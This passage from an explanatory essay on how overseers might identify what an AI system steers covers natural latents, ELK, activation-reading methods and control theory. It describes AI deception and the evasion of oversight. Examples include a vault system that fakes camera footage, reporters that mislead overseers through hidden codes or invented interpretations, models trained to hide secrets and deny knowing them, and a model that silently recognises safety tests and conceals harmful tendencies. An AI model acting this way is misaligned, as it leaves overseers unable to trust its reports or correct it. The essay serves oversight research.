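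De Blanc tested this method on a system whose model of the world is a corridor with four locations and whose goal is to stand at the right end. The corridor turns out to have five locations. The system's sensors show only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. The best map from ten runs of a search program matched the two ends correctly and sent the middle location of the new corridor to either of the two inner locations of the old one with about equal probability. The translated goal gives the right end a value of 1 and everywhere else 0, which is the intuitive answer. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large models.

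### The same problem in reverse

An overseer looking for an unknown target has to work in the opposite direction, from the machine's model to a human description. De Blanc's corridor shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the system uses the five-location model and its target is the middle location, while the overseer still believes there are four locations. Translating the target with de Blanc's second map (a calculation not in his paper) gives the overseer's four locations values of 0, 0.27, 0.28 and 0. The system strongly prefers one location, which the overseer's model does not contain, but the overseer would conclude that it weakly prefers to stay away from the ends.

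Someone searching for an unknown quantity has no labelled examples to train a probe on. The model may contain thousands of internal quantities, most of them unrelated to what it steers, and the searcher may not recognize the right one when they find it. Translating a quantity into the nearest human concept can also leave out the difference between the two that matters.

Translating a system's concepts for its overseer is in one respect easier than translating a developer's goal for the system. The developer needs an accurate translation because a powerful system may exploit any error in it. The overseer may only need to know that the system is steering something unfamiliar, which is already a reason to investigate.

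*Asking without Telling* (2020) is an early attempt to identify a model's own categories. It trains a classifier on a yes-or-no question but makes it sort the cases into subclasses that nobody has labelled. Applied to the language models BERT and ELMo, the method recovered familiar categories, such as whether a name refers to a person. It also found distinctions missing from the standard human labels, including one between large and small numbers, though people already had that concept and could easily name it once they saw it.

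### When two observers must share a concept

Overseers may rarely lack a concept for what an AI steers if a shared environment leads a wide variety of minds to form roughly the same concepts. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth defends this idea, known as the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem about when one observer's concept must be recoverable from another's.

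A *latent variable* is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Let X₁ and X₂ be two sets of observations, such as the detailed states of two well-separated parts of a gas. A latent variable Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so for someone who knows Λ, seeing one gives no further information about the other.
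- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

In a gas at equilibrium, temperature approximately meets both conditions. An observer can estimate it precisely from either part of the gas and, once they know it, can learn almost nothing about the motion of the molecules in one part from the motion of those in the other.

Suppose a system and an overseer make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent variable that satisfies mediation. By the theorem, the system's latent is guaranteed to be a function of the overseer's latent, whichever one the overseer uses, if and only if the system's latent is natural.

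A short argument shows why natural latents have this property. Given the value of the overseer's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so anything computed from X₁ is independent of anything computed from X₂. By redundancy, the system's latent can be computed from either X₁ or X₂, and the two results always agree. Two independent quantities that always agree must be constant, so the overseer's latent determines the system's.

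The other half of the theorem follows because X₁ and X₂ each trivially satisfy mediation, so the overseer could use either one as its latent. A latent that is a function of every latent the overseer might use must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also a function of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

Wentworth and Lorell work through an approximate case with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Someone flips the coin in two batches of 1,000. One observer describes the coin by its bias, and the other by the median of a batch, meaning whether heads or tails came up more often. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, and the median satisfies redundancy approximately because both batches usually have the same median. On average, someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first, mostly from coins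 that are nearly fair. By the theorem, the bias therefore determines the median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

The median does not determine the bias, since a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and one that lands heads 95% of the time will almost always have the same median. The theorem allows this because the median fails mediation. Even when we know that heads were in the majority, the first batch still provides a lot of information about the second. An overseer who thought only in medians would therefore not be guaranteed to be able to express a target that depended on the bias.

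The theorem can start from a concept in the machine's model, which is the direction an overseer needs. But its assumptions may not hold for advanced AI. It requires the overseer and the machine to make the same predictions about the observations, and a more capable system may predict them better than its overseer. They must also agree on how to divide the world into parts. Wentworth and Lorell note that some sets of observations have no natural latent, even approximately. Actions can also remove a natural latent that did exist. For example, if a system keeps one part of a gas hot and the other cold, no single temperature describes both.

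An even bigger limitation is that the theorem guarantees that a function exists, but not that it is short. If the overseer's latent is the complete record of X₁, the system's natural latent is a function of it, but the overseer may not know which function. The theorem therefore guarantees that the overseer's latent contains the information, but not that the overseer has the concept. The result is stronger if the overseer's latent is also natural, since each latent then determines the other. Even then, the overseer and the system have to work out which words refer to which latents. The same difficulty arises in *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting a system to report what it knows.

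Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect systems to use natural latents where they exist. A natural latent is the smallest quantity that satisfies mediation, so a system that can pass only limited information between parts of a calculation will tend to represent it. It is also the largest quantity that satisfies redundancy, so a system whose reasoning must still work when individual inputs are lost will tend to track it.

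### Do different networks represent the world alike?

Wentworth and Lorell also point to evidence that concepts already converge. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have identified most of the possible meanings before they hear the word. Different neural networks also seem to develop similar internal representations. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that such networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality", which they called the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) describes two of the reasons researchers expect this: standard training methods tend to find structurally simple representations, and fewer representations can support many tasks than can support one.

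The evidence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common scores rise with the size of the networks even when their representations are unrelated. One of these scores, *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), runs from 0 to 1 and compares the overall pattern of similarities among inputs in two networks. If each network represents 1,000 inputs by purely random numbers, the standard form of CKA averages about 0.09 with 100 numbers per input and about 0.33 with 500. Depth creates another bias, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks therefore have more chances to produce a high score, with 144 comparisons for two 12-layer networks and 2,304 for two 48-layer networks.

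Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling which representation belonged to which input and checking whether the real score exceeded the scores from the shuffled data. When they reported the best match among many layers, they applied the same selection to the shuffled data. After this correction, the apparent convergence in overall similarity largely disappeared.

A different kind of similarity survived, based on which inputs are nearest neighbours. For each input, researchers can list its k nearest neighbours in each network and count how many appear on both lists. For n inputs, the overlap expected by chance is k/(n − 1), or 1% for ten neighbours among 1,001 inputs, regardless of the networks' widths. The measured overlap remained significant even between vision and language models, although the distances to the neighbours did not match. *What Converges in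 the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also finds that relations among inputs converge while exact distances do not. It adds a measure of how separate clusters join into larger ones, and reports the same pattern in models of video and text.

These results offer moderate support for shared concepts. If two networks group inputs in similar ways, a concept that matches one of the groups will probably carry over from one network to the other, but a concept that depends on an exact distance, such as a threshold within a group, may not. Similar networks might also share concepts that people lack. Most of the research concerns images and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports that little research has tested whether convergence extends to models that predict how actions change the world, a kind of prediction a system needs to steer deliberately.

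### Chess concepts that were new to grandmasters

The evidence from chess is mixed. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's internal activity.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people did not. They first ran positions from AlphaZero's and grandmasters' games through the network and counted the independent directions its activity covered for each set. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857, although the AlphaZero positions were slightly less varied as inputs. This suggested that AlphaZero's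 play involved something absent from human play.

They then searched for individual concepts, which they defined as directions in the network's internal activity:

1. They selected positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves.
2. AlphaZero plans by exploring possible continuations. For each position, they compared the internal activity z⁺ along the continuation it chose with the activity z⁻ along worse ones. They looked for a vector v with v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step, or the reverse if the plan was to avoid something, and minimized the sum of the absolute values of its entries so that most would be zero.
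3. They tested whether examples of the concept could teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the best moves. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They checked whether directions taken from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct the vector better than directions taken from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remainder.

Of every 1,000 candidates, fewer than 20 would pass both filters. None of these steps requires a list of concepts to look for.

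Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. The table shows how often they chose AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
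| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they solved 25% of the puzzles before studying and 47% afterward. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that error looks too small. For those counts and a net gain of 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain would then be at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still reasonable evidence of improvement but much weaker than the published standard error implies.

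Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept. The puzzles may have varied in difficulty, and studying the solutions may have encouraged the grandmasters to look for counterintuitive moves in general. No comparison group studied strong but unrelated moves, so the experiment cannot separate this general effect from learning the specific concepts.

One of the concepts shows how hard it can be to put such knowledge into words. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, then retreated it to the same square, and later gave up its queen for a long-term advantage. In another puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero prepared an unconventional pawn sacrifice near its own king. The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before studying and two of four afterward.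 Yet Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be clear what the examples have in common. They add that describing a new concept in words will make it resemble old ones, because words already refer to familiar ideas.

The results suggest that an overseer could sometimes learn to recognize a missing concept from examples without being able to define it, but this may not work for every missing concept. The third step discards any concept that another network cannot learn from examples, so the study does not show how many such concepts exist. The discarded candidates may also include many that were familiar or applied to only one position. Chess made the search easier, because AlphaZero's planning supplied chosen and rejected continuations, and its choice of move provided an answer to test against.

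AlphaZero's designers knew its final goal because they trained it to win. The unfamiliar concepts described what it tried to bring about along the way. So a system with a familiar goal can still pursue intermediate conditions that experts have no concept for.

### Shared concepts do not guarantee a shared target

An AI system's target could lack a short definition even if the system described the world with exactly the same concepts as its overseer. For example, a chatbot's reward could be a weighted sum of 1,000 yes-or-no features of its answers, all of which people understand, such as whether the answer contains an apology. If each weight has ten possible values, specifying the weights can take 1,000 × log₂ 10, or about 3,300 bits, and there may be no shorter way to describe the sum. The overseer of a system that steered this sum would have no concept for it, despite understanding every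 feature.

A target doesn't have to be a natural latent either. The inverter steers "A and B differ", but without the inverter, seeing only A or only B leaves a full bit of uncertainty about whether they differ. The statement therefore fails the redundancy condition completely. This target is easy to put into words, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that others of this kind will be.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) provides some evidence that models can represent a problem similarly and then use the information differently. The models' representations had a CKA similarity of 0.875 before they reached a decision and 0.274 afterward. The first figure may be inflated for the reasons Gröger and colleagues identified, but width alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because layers of the same language model usually have the same width. The paper compares how models solve problems,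 so it provides only indirect evidence about their targets.

An optimist could reply that training also favours simple targets. If a system shares its overseer's concepts and its target is simple in terms of them, the overseer can describe the target briefly too. This reply would close the gap in the argument, but it needs evidence about what trained systems steer, and the convergence studies mostly compare how networks represent images, video and text.

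## Asking the system what it knows

An overseer could ask a system what it steers and treat the answer as evidence. This raises the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *Latent knowledge* is information that a model has and uses but does not state. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to align powerful AI systems.

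### The guarded diamond

In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Its core is a *predictor*, a model that takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will record next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. But swapping the diamond for a convincing fake, or putting a picture in front of the camera, would produce footage that looks just as good. Extra cameras help only until the system finds actions that fake their footage too.

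If the predictor gets the footage right in such cases, its internal activity must somehow reflect the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to add a *reporter*, which reads this activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" Developers would train the reporter on cases that people can judge with confidence and hope that it also answers honestly in harder ones.

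Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The *direct translator* converts what the predictor has inferred into human terms. For instance, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they are inside the vault. The *human simulator* uses only the footage and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would believe.

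| What happens | Predicted footage | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Diamond on its pedestal | Diamond is there | Diamond is there |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | Diamond is gone | Diamond is gone |
| A thief clumsily covers the camera with a picture and takes the diamond | Picture with a visible edge | Diamond is gone | Diamond is gone |
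| A thief does the same without a trace | Diamond on its pedestal | Diamond is gone | Diamond is there |

The reporters disagree only in the last row, where people cannot supply a reliable label. Worse, mistakes in the labels make training favour the human simulator. If people mislabel 20 of 10,000 training cases, a perfect human simulator matches all 10,000 labels, while a perfect translator matches only 9,980.

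The human simulator's answer depends only on the overseer's record, so it misses anything the record omits, as did the overseer who logged only switches A and B.

### Three attempts to separate the reporters

Christiano and colleagues assess each training method by looking for a conceivable situation in which it would produce the wrong reporter. They reject the method if they find one, however unlikely the situation.

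One proposal is to get labels from someone who knows more than the footage shows. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the footage truthfully. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing has happened. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the label wrong, but one that imitates an observer who checks all 100 gets it right. The second reporter still fails if the system exploits something no person knows, such as an undiscovered way to corrupt a chip's memory. AI assistants could teach people more, but training an assistant that can explain everything the predictor has learned might cost far more than training the predictor.

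Another proposal is to favour the simpler reporter. The human simulator needs a complete model of how people reason about the world, whereas the translator needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones. This may fail for a very large predictor, because the dictionary may grow with the predictor while the human model stays the same size. Suppose, for illustration, that the human model takes 50 million bits and the dictionary takes a tenth as many bits as the predictor. The translator is then simpler for a predictor of 100 million bits, where the dictionary takes 10 million, but more complex for a predictor of one billion bits, where it takes 100 million. Limiting the reporter's computing time runs into a similar problem, but Christiano and colleagues consider that approach more hopeful because the translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done.

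The third idea comes from a contest that drew 197 proposals and awarded prizes to 32 of them, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. One winner proposed penalizing reporters whose answers change abruptly when the world changes only slightly. For example, suppose a thief slides a screen in front of the camera in one second, then repeats the theft, halving the time with each attempt. The tenth attempt takes about two thousandths of a second, short enough to fall between two frames. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event, and the translator reports a theft in both, but the human simulator reports a theft in the first nine attempts and a safe diamond in the tenth.

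To use this idea, developers need a measure of how much the world has changed. The obvious measure is the change in the predictor's internal activity, but it can fail if the predictor stores its knowledge as something like sentences. Inserting the word "not" would then completely change a sentence's meaning with only a slight change in activity, so the translator's answers could change more than the simulator's.

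These counterexamples show that a method could fail, but not how often it would fail on real networks. Christiano estimated that there was perhaps a 50% chance that some method works even in the worst case.

### When the overseer has no question to ask

ELK starts from a question that the overseer can state. Instead of installing a sensor, an overseer with a reliable reporter could ask whether switch C is on, as long as the model's internal activity reflected C. The overseer could also have a program ask about every even-or-odd rule for twenty switches. But an overseer can ask directly only about concepts that somebody has already thought of, such as C or even-or-odd rules.

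Christiano and colleagues deliberately leave out such cases. They want answers to questions that already mean something to people, and they accept that this may miss important events that people have "no way to ask about". In one of their examples, Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and Bob says 7 because tiny machines in his brain influenced one of his neurons. They would let a reporter attribute this answer to chance, because people expect no other explanation for a random choice. But if Alice asked for the capital of France and the machines made Bob say "Paris", it would be wrong to report that he had learned this at school.

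The first case is a problem for an overseer looking for unlisted targets, because a system could steer something through choices that people think are random. For example, the delivery robot's preference for a wireless signal looked like random error.

Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that answers to ordinary questions are enough for safety. If people can confirm that they are alive, healthy and safe, they can leave harder questions to their wiser future selves. This would protect people if a system pursuing a hidden target harmed them in ways they could recognize. The argument is less convincing for gradual influence, such as a recommender that narrows its users' tastes over months. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty, that human development could go wrong without anything looking obviously wrong.

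An overseer could also ask an open question, without naming a candidate, such as "What would you act to restore if it were disturbed?" The right answer for the latch would be "switch C". But the system may not contain the answer. A thermostat restores the temperature without representing that it does so. A system that plans by predicting its own future actions is more likely to have this information.

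It would also be hard to train a reporter to answer the question honestly. Developers know the right answer only for systems whose targets they have identified, so they would have to train the reporter on those. A reporter that gave the answer people would expect could do as well in training as an honest one, and it would then attribute a familiar target to every unfamiliar system.

Even an honest reporter has to put its answer into the overseer's words. If a chatbot steers a weighted sum of 1,000 features of its answers, a full reply would list all 1,000 weights. The list would be accurate and in familiar terms, but the overseer would still have little idea of what the chatbot was doing. A one-sentence summary would be easier to understand but would leave out most of the features.

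But the overseer may not need a full description. It could ask a yes-or-no question, such as "Would you restore anything that I could not describe in a sentence?", and a "yes" would be a reason to investigate. The system could also give examples of situations that differ in the quantity it steers, much as grandmasters learned concepts that are hard to put into words from AlphaZero's puzzles.

A reporter could also warn the overseer when a familiar word covers things that differ in an important way. In the 18th century, people did not know that "jade" referred to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If a process had turned a piece of jadeite into nephrite, "the jade is still there" would have been true but left out the change. To decide whether to add a warning, the reporter would check whether its answer depended on how people might later refine the word. Developers might train this skill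 by having experts answer questions as if for people who do not know a modern distinction.

A solution to ELK as Christiano and colleagues define it would therefore help with quantities that somebody thinks to ask about. If the overseer lacks the concept needed to ask about a quantity, they would need honest answers to open questions. Getting those answers is a harder problem, and they might still provide only a warning.

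### Would automatic translation prove too much?

One argument against automatic ontology identification, the matching of a machine's concepts to human ones, is that it would imply something impossible. The argument has four steps:

1. People correctly label a set of easy cases.
2. An automatic method uses these labels to find a reporter that never answers "yes" wrongly, and that correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the set.
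3. Developers add the new cases to the set and repeat the process with a new predictor.
4. If every round adds at least one case, the process can stop only when it has covered them all.

The trouble comes with very unfamiliar cases, such as a plan that replaces an object with its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. A diamond would be just as good as before, but a dog would seem healthy and then starve, because its body could not use any food on Earth. Whether "the dog is healthy" should cover this case depends on what people want for their dogs. A method that classified every case correctly would have to extract those values from labels for easy cases, which do not contain them. Proponents of this argument conclude that such a method is unlikely to exist, although they looked for a formal contradiction and did not find one.

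The fourth step has a gap, because a process can keep adding cases forever without covering them all. For example, a program that can tell whether a short essay is about astrology might learn, in each round, to ignore one more blank space at the end of an essay. It could then classify some new texts after every round without ever learning anything more about astrology.

The guarantee in the second step is also unrealistic. If each round has an independent 1% chance of adding a wrong label, the chance of at least one wrong label after 100 rounds is 63%, and later rounds will build on the mistake.

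Another reply is that the reporter could decline to answer ambiguous questions, and the overseer could choose plans for which the answer is clear. Defenders of the argument respond that recognizing ambiguity also requires knowledge of human values. For example, moving a dog one metre to the left is harmless and mirroring it is not, though both are simple geometric changes. This is a good objection to a method meant to be safe in every possible situation. But the argument does not rule out a reporter with a much weaker guarantee, which answers only when a case closely resembles the labelled ones.

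### Interpretations that make the approved answers true

The other argument is that a reporter can learn the wrong meanings for its words. It connects words to parts of the predictor's activity, but training checks only whether its answers match the ones people approved, and many wrong connections can pass this check.

A rough calculation shows how easily this can happen. Suppose the predictor has 10 million internal units, each either on or off, and people have approved answers to "Is the diamond there?" in 20 cases. A unit unrelated to the diamond has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching all 20 answers, so about ten such units would fit. If the reporter can also use the rule "these two units agree", about 48 million pairs would fit. With 60 labelled cases, the expected number of pairs that match by chance falls below 0.0001.

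More labels can therefore remove accidental matches, but they don't rule out a reporter that first works out which answer people would approve and then chooses an interpretation of the predictor's activity that makes this answer true. Such a reporter can fit any number of labels. It behaves like the human simulator, but it refers to the predictor's activity every time, so developers can't exclude it just by requiring the reporter to use that activity. If it had to explain an unfamiliar target, it could interpret the activity as the pursuit of something familiar.

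Developers could require each word to have the same simple meaning in every case. They could also test the meanings by intervention. One prize-winning proposal is to change the predictor's activity just enough for the reporter to say that the diamond is gone, rerun the rest of the predictor, and check whether the reporter's other answers change in a sensible way. The Alignment Research Center describes a dishonest reporter that would pass this test. It monitors one part of the activity for interference, treats any change there as a coded message about what to pretend, and makes up answers to fit. This seems an elaborate trick for training to discover, so the test may still be useful in practice.

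A different remedy is to train the reporter on researchers' findings about what particular parts of the network do. Researchers could also follow each concept from the point in training when it first appears. The reporter would then learn from evidence about the predictor as well as from people's opinions about the diamond. This argument is more worrying for an overseer than the other, because it applies even to a reporter that only has to work on ordinary cases.

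### Getting models to reveal planted secrets

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while refusing to reveal it. A smaller language model, acting as auditor, then used various techniques to try to guess the secret.

| Secret | How the model used it | What the auditor knew | Guesses allowed |
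|---|---|---|---|
| A word, such as "gold" | It gave hints but never said the word | The model has a secret word | 1 |
| An instruction in Base64, an encoding that makes text unreadable at a glance | It followed the instruction | The model follows an encoded instruction | 5 |
| The user's gender | It gave advice suited to that gender | The model knows the user's gender | 1, from two options |

The gender model is the most similar to the accidental cases. Its 500 main training examples never stated the user's gender, but every answer suited a user of the same gender, and the model inferred which. When someone asked directly, it denied knowing the user's gender.

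The most effective techniques were to write the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. Techniques that read the model's internal activity also consistently improved the auditor's guesses, but were less effective. The experimenters knew every secret and told the auditor what kind to look for, which made the task much easier than searching for an unknown target. Most of the secrets also fit into a few words, which suited starting the reply for the model. But "My secret is:" does not name a topic, so the result is somewhat encouraging for overseers who want to ask open questions.

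### Turning internal activity into text

An overseer could avoid relying on a model's own answers by having a second model read the first one's internal activity. *Activation Oracles* (2025) tests language models that take another model's activity as input and answer questions about it. These oracles recovered information that a model had learned in fine-tuning and that did not appear in the prompt, including biographical facts and harmful tendencies. They had not been trained on activity from fine-tuned models. As in the previous experiment, the researchers knew the answers.

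A correct answer doesn't prove that the oracle read the activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, warns that such systems may exploit shortcuts. As with the two reporters, an oracle that guesses well from context would be hard to distinguish from one that translates the activity.

A missing answer is also hard to interpret, because the oracle may be unable to describe something that the activity does represent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) draws this distinction and finds that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts. Other answers are too generic to check. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which this was true of about half of the oracles' free-text answers.

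Models also seem to describe themselves poorly in some respects. The same paper cites an experiment in which a simple classifier could predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer was correct, while the model's written confidence was almost useless for predicting this. The experimenters had to know the correct answers to run the test. It covered only confidence in single answers, but if a model can't report even that accurately, its account of its own trained tendencies may also be unreliable.

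*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs neither a question nor a known answer. One language model describes a piece of internal activity in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. By the researchers' measures, the descriptions also became more informative during training.

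This design closely resembles a common proposal from the ELK contest, in which a second model uses the reporter's answers to guess the predictor's activity. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample was that the reporter could hide a code in its phrasing, so that the second model guessed accurately even though the answers were misleading. Some entrants proposed removing everything but the meaning from the answers, which a developer might attempt by paraphrasing each one before the second model reads it. Paraphrasing would defeat simple codes, but not one that used the content of the answers, such as made-up details that nobody could check.

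Noqta's news report *Anthropic Translates Claude's Thoughts Into Plain English With Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 that used the method. The audit found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this. Finding such cases is closer to a real search than recovering a planted secret is, although the auditors already had the idea that a model might recognize a test.

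### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which looks for concepts that a model is ready to put into words even if it never does so. At each layer of a network, they measured how a small change in the activity would affect the final layer, both at the current position in the text and at later ones. They then averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. The readout for a piece of activity h is

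$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J h))$$

Here *norm* rescales the result. The matrix W_U, which the model normally uses to choose its next token, then scores every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activity would, on average, make the model more likely to output now or later.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the readout included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. The readout included "secretly" and "trick" in a model with a trained tendency to write malicious code, and "reward" and "bias" in one that had learned to exploit biases in the reward models used for training. The researchers knew about both tendencies beforehand. During safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the readout, which suggested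 that the model recognized the test. When the researchers removed these representations, the model sometimes showed harmful tendencies that it had otherwise concealed.

Gurnee and colleagues also found evidence that models reason with the concepts they are ready to express. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when no one interrupted it, and removing the new representations largely reversed the improvement. The researchers had chosen the principles, so they knew what to look for here too.

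The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, although the paper also describes extensions to longer phrases. This seriously limits its use for missing concepts. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a ranked list of ten conveys at most about 166 bits, while the chatbot's weighted sum may require about 3,300. An overseer could combine many readouts but would still have to work out what the words had in common.

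The method also cannot read most of the features that a model represents. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the features it can read, the model struggled with complex reasoning but could still speak fluently and make many automatic inferences. A habit such as the repeated goodbyes at Meta might depend entirely on this automatic processing, in which case the model could keep producing goodbyes without being able to report why.

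## Finding a steered quantity from behaviour, without a list of candidates

A habit that a model cannot report may still affect the model's surroundings. An overseer could ignore the model's words and internal activity, record many quantities in those surroundings, and look for those that vary with the model's actions. But this search can miss the quantities the model controls best, because the better a system controls a quantity, the less that quantity varies with anything.

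### Why a well-controlled quantity looks unaffected

Economists call this problem *Milton Friedman's thermostat*. The American Prospect quotes a blog post that explains it with a car on a hilly road. The driver keeps the speed constant by pressing the pedal down going uphill and easing off going downhill. A passenger who knew nothing about cars would see the pedal moving, the slope changing and the speed staying the same, and might conclude that neither the pedal nor the slope affects the speed. In a passage quoted in *The success of monetarism and the death of the correlation*, Friedman wrote that the US Federal Reserve seemed to have "acquired the thermostat" around 1985, when it began adjusting the money supply to offset other changes in the economy.

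Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, measured the effect in a simulated controller. The controlled quantity p is the sum of the controller's action o and a random disturbance d. To keep p at zero, the controller changes o at a rate of −100p. In a run of 1,000 simulated seconds, the standard deviation of the disturbance was 23.2 times that of the controlled quantity.

| Pair | Direct causal link | Correlation |
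|---|---|---|
| Action and controlled quantity | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and controlled quantity | Yes | 0.043 |
| Action and disturbance | No, only through the controlled quantity | −0.999 |

The correlations are close to zero wherever there is a direct link. For the action, this follows from a short proof in the paper. The controlled quantity is proportional to the action's rate of change, and a varying quantity that ends where it began has no correlation with its own rate of change:

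$$\int o\,\dot{o}\;dt = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(o_{\text{end}}^2 - o_{\text{start}}^2\right) = 0$$

The disturbance equals p − o. Since p and o are uncorrelated, the covariance of p and d is just the variance of p, which gives

$$\text{corr}(p, d) = \frac{\text{sd}(p)}{\text{sd}(d)} = \frac{1}{23.2} = 0.043$$

Kennaway considers 0.043 indistinguishable from zero, but this calculation, which is not in the paper, predicts exactly that value, so the trace is probably real. A controller that worked ten times better would leave a trace ten times fainter.

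The controlled quantity is also hard to find when some of the disturbance is unmeasured. An observer who knew the action and the whole disturbance could add them to get the controlled quantity exactly. When Kennaway hid a tenth of the disturbance's variance, the correlation between the observer's sum and the controlled quantity fell from 1 to 0.13.

The one strong correlation, between action and disturbance, can mislead an observer in another way. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, describes a bird whose eyes are fixed in its head. If a bug moves across its view, the bird turns its head by almost exactly the same angle. Any bird that keeps the bug's image centred has to turn by that angle, so the relation mostly reflects the geometry of the situation, but an observer could think it shows how the bird's brain converts what it sees into movement.

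A lack of correlation does not prove that something is under control. A pedal disconnected from the engine also has no correlation with speed. To tell the two cases apart, the observer has to know that something should have changed the speed but did not.

### The test for the controlled variable

Powers, a control engineer, argued that control systems control what they sense, and that their actions vary as much as necessary to do so. The method he developed for finding out what a system controls is called the *test for the controlled variable*:

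1. Guess a quantity that the system might be steering.
2. Choose a disturbance that should change this quantity, and work out how large the change would be if nothing opposed it.
3. Apply the disturbance, keeping it small and slow enough for the system to counteract.
4. Measure the change. If it is as large as expected, reject the guess and try another.
5. If it is much smaller, look for an action of the system that varied in a way that cancelled the disturbance.
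6. Think of similar quantities that would also have stayed steady, find a disturbance that affects only some of them, and repeat the test.

The last step is necessary because a guess may be close without being right. Suppose an observer guesses that a heater controls the average temperature of a room. If someone opens a window, the heater works harder and the average hardly changes, which is consistent with the guess. Kennaway points out that a candle next to the thermostat makes the rest of the room colder, because the thermostat senses only its own temperature. This result rules out the average temperature as the controlled quantity, but not the temperature at the thermostat. Without the test, someone who saw the heater slow down whenever the candle was lit might look for a candle sensor.

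A demonstration on the website Mindreadings applies the test to a person who adjusts a rectangle's width to keep its "size" constant while a computer varies its height. "Size" could mean area or perimeter, for example. If a 10 cm square grows to a height of 15 cm, a person controlling area will reduce the width to 6.7 cm, and one controlling perimeter will reduce it to 5 cm. The target can also be a relation. In Mindreadings' *Just Following Instructions*, a person seems to control the size of a disk until a second disk nearby starts to vary, which shows that the person was controlling how the two disks compare.

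The test can also give the wrong answer if the disturbance changes too fast. When Kennaway made the disturbance vary ten times faster than the controller could respond, the pattern of correlations changed completely. An overseer who saw only disturbances this fast could conclude that the system was not controlling anything.

The system leaves a fraction 1/(1 + G) of a disturbance uncancelled, where G is the *loop gain*, or how strongly the system's action pushes back for each unit of error. Powers estimated that G was typically at least 30 for the people in his experiments, so they typically cancelled at least about 97% of the disturbance.

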